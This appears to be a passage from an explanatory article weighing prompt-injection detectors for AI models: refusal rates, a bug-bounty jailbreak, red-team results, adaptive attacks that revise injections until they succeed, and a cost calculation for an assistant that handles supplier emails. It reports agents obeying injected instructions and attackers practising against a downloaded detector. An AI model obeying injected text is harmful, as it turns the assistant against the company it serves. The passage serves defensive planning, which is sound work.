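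Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but the drop is about 32 per cent when measured against the first-generation system in the table. In the same announcement, Anthropic also counts one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty against the first generation, although Sharma and colleagues reported none.

On the red teamers' attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an outside classifier's than two outside classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A team that wants a second detector should probably choose one that works differently from the first, and so is less likely to miss the same attacks, even if another detector performs slightly better on its own.

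### How far to rely on a detector

Critics object to treating a detector as a *security boundary*, a barrier that holds however an attacker words the attack. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models don't enforce such a boundary between instructions and data. The Record quotes him as saying the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he adds that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

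*AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company Zuplo, argues that a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks on the first try only delays someone who can keep trying. Results from adaptive attacks support this. Chen and colleagues found that injections replayed unchanged worked on only a few per cent of tasks, but succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time, on average, after an automated attacker revised them. Those attacks targeted agents, though, and don't give a success rate against any particular detector.

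A detector can be useful without being a security boundary. Anthropic's engineers write that protection at the level of the model "can't stand alone", yet the company runs several such safeguards. A detector stops low-effort, copied attacks and makes an attacker spend time on the rest. It also produces alerts, which a simple ban on sending files to strangers may not do. If a detector has an independent 80 per cent chance of flagging each attack email, an attacker who sends five has a 99.97 per cent chance of triggering at least one alert. That helps only if a person notices the alert among the false ones, and an attacker who has practised on a downloaded copy of the detector may need just one email.

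The disagreement matters most when a company could limit the damage another way. Suppose it requires a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, and this reduces average harm from $5,000 to $500. At 5 per cent obedience, the expected loss without a detector falls from $25,000 to $2,500. Point B would save only another $250, and point A would cost more than it saved. If the company can't add such a control without making the assistant useless, point B still saves $11,500.

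That calculation assumes the company could survive the attacks that get through. Before relying on it, the owner should ask what would happen if the detector missed every injection for a week. If the company couldn't survive the resulting loss, a better threshold won't solve the problem, and the assistant shouldn't have the permission that makes such a loss possible.
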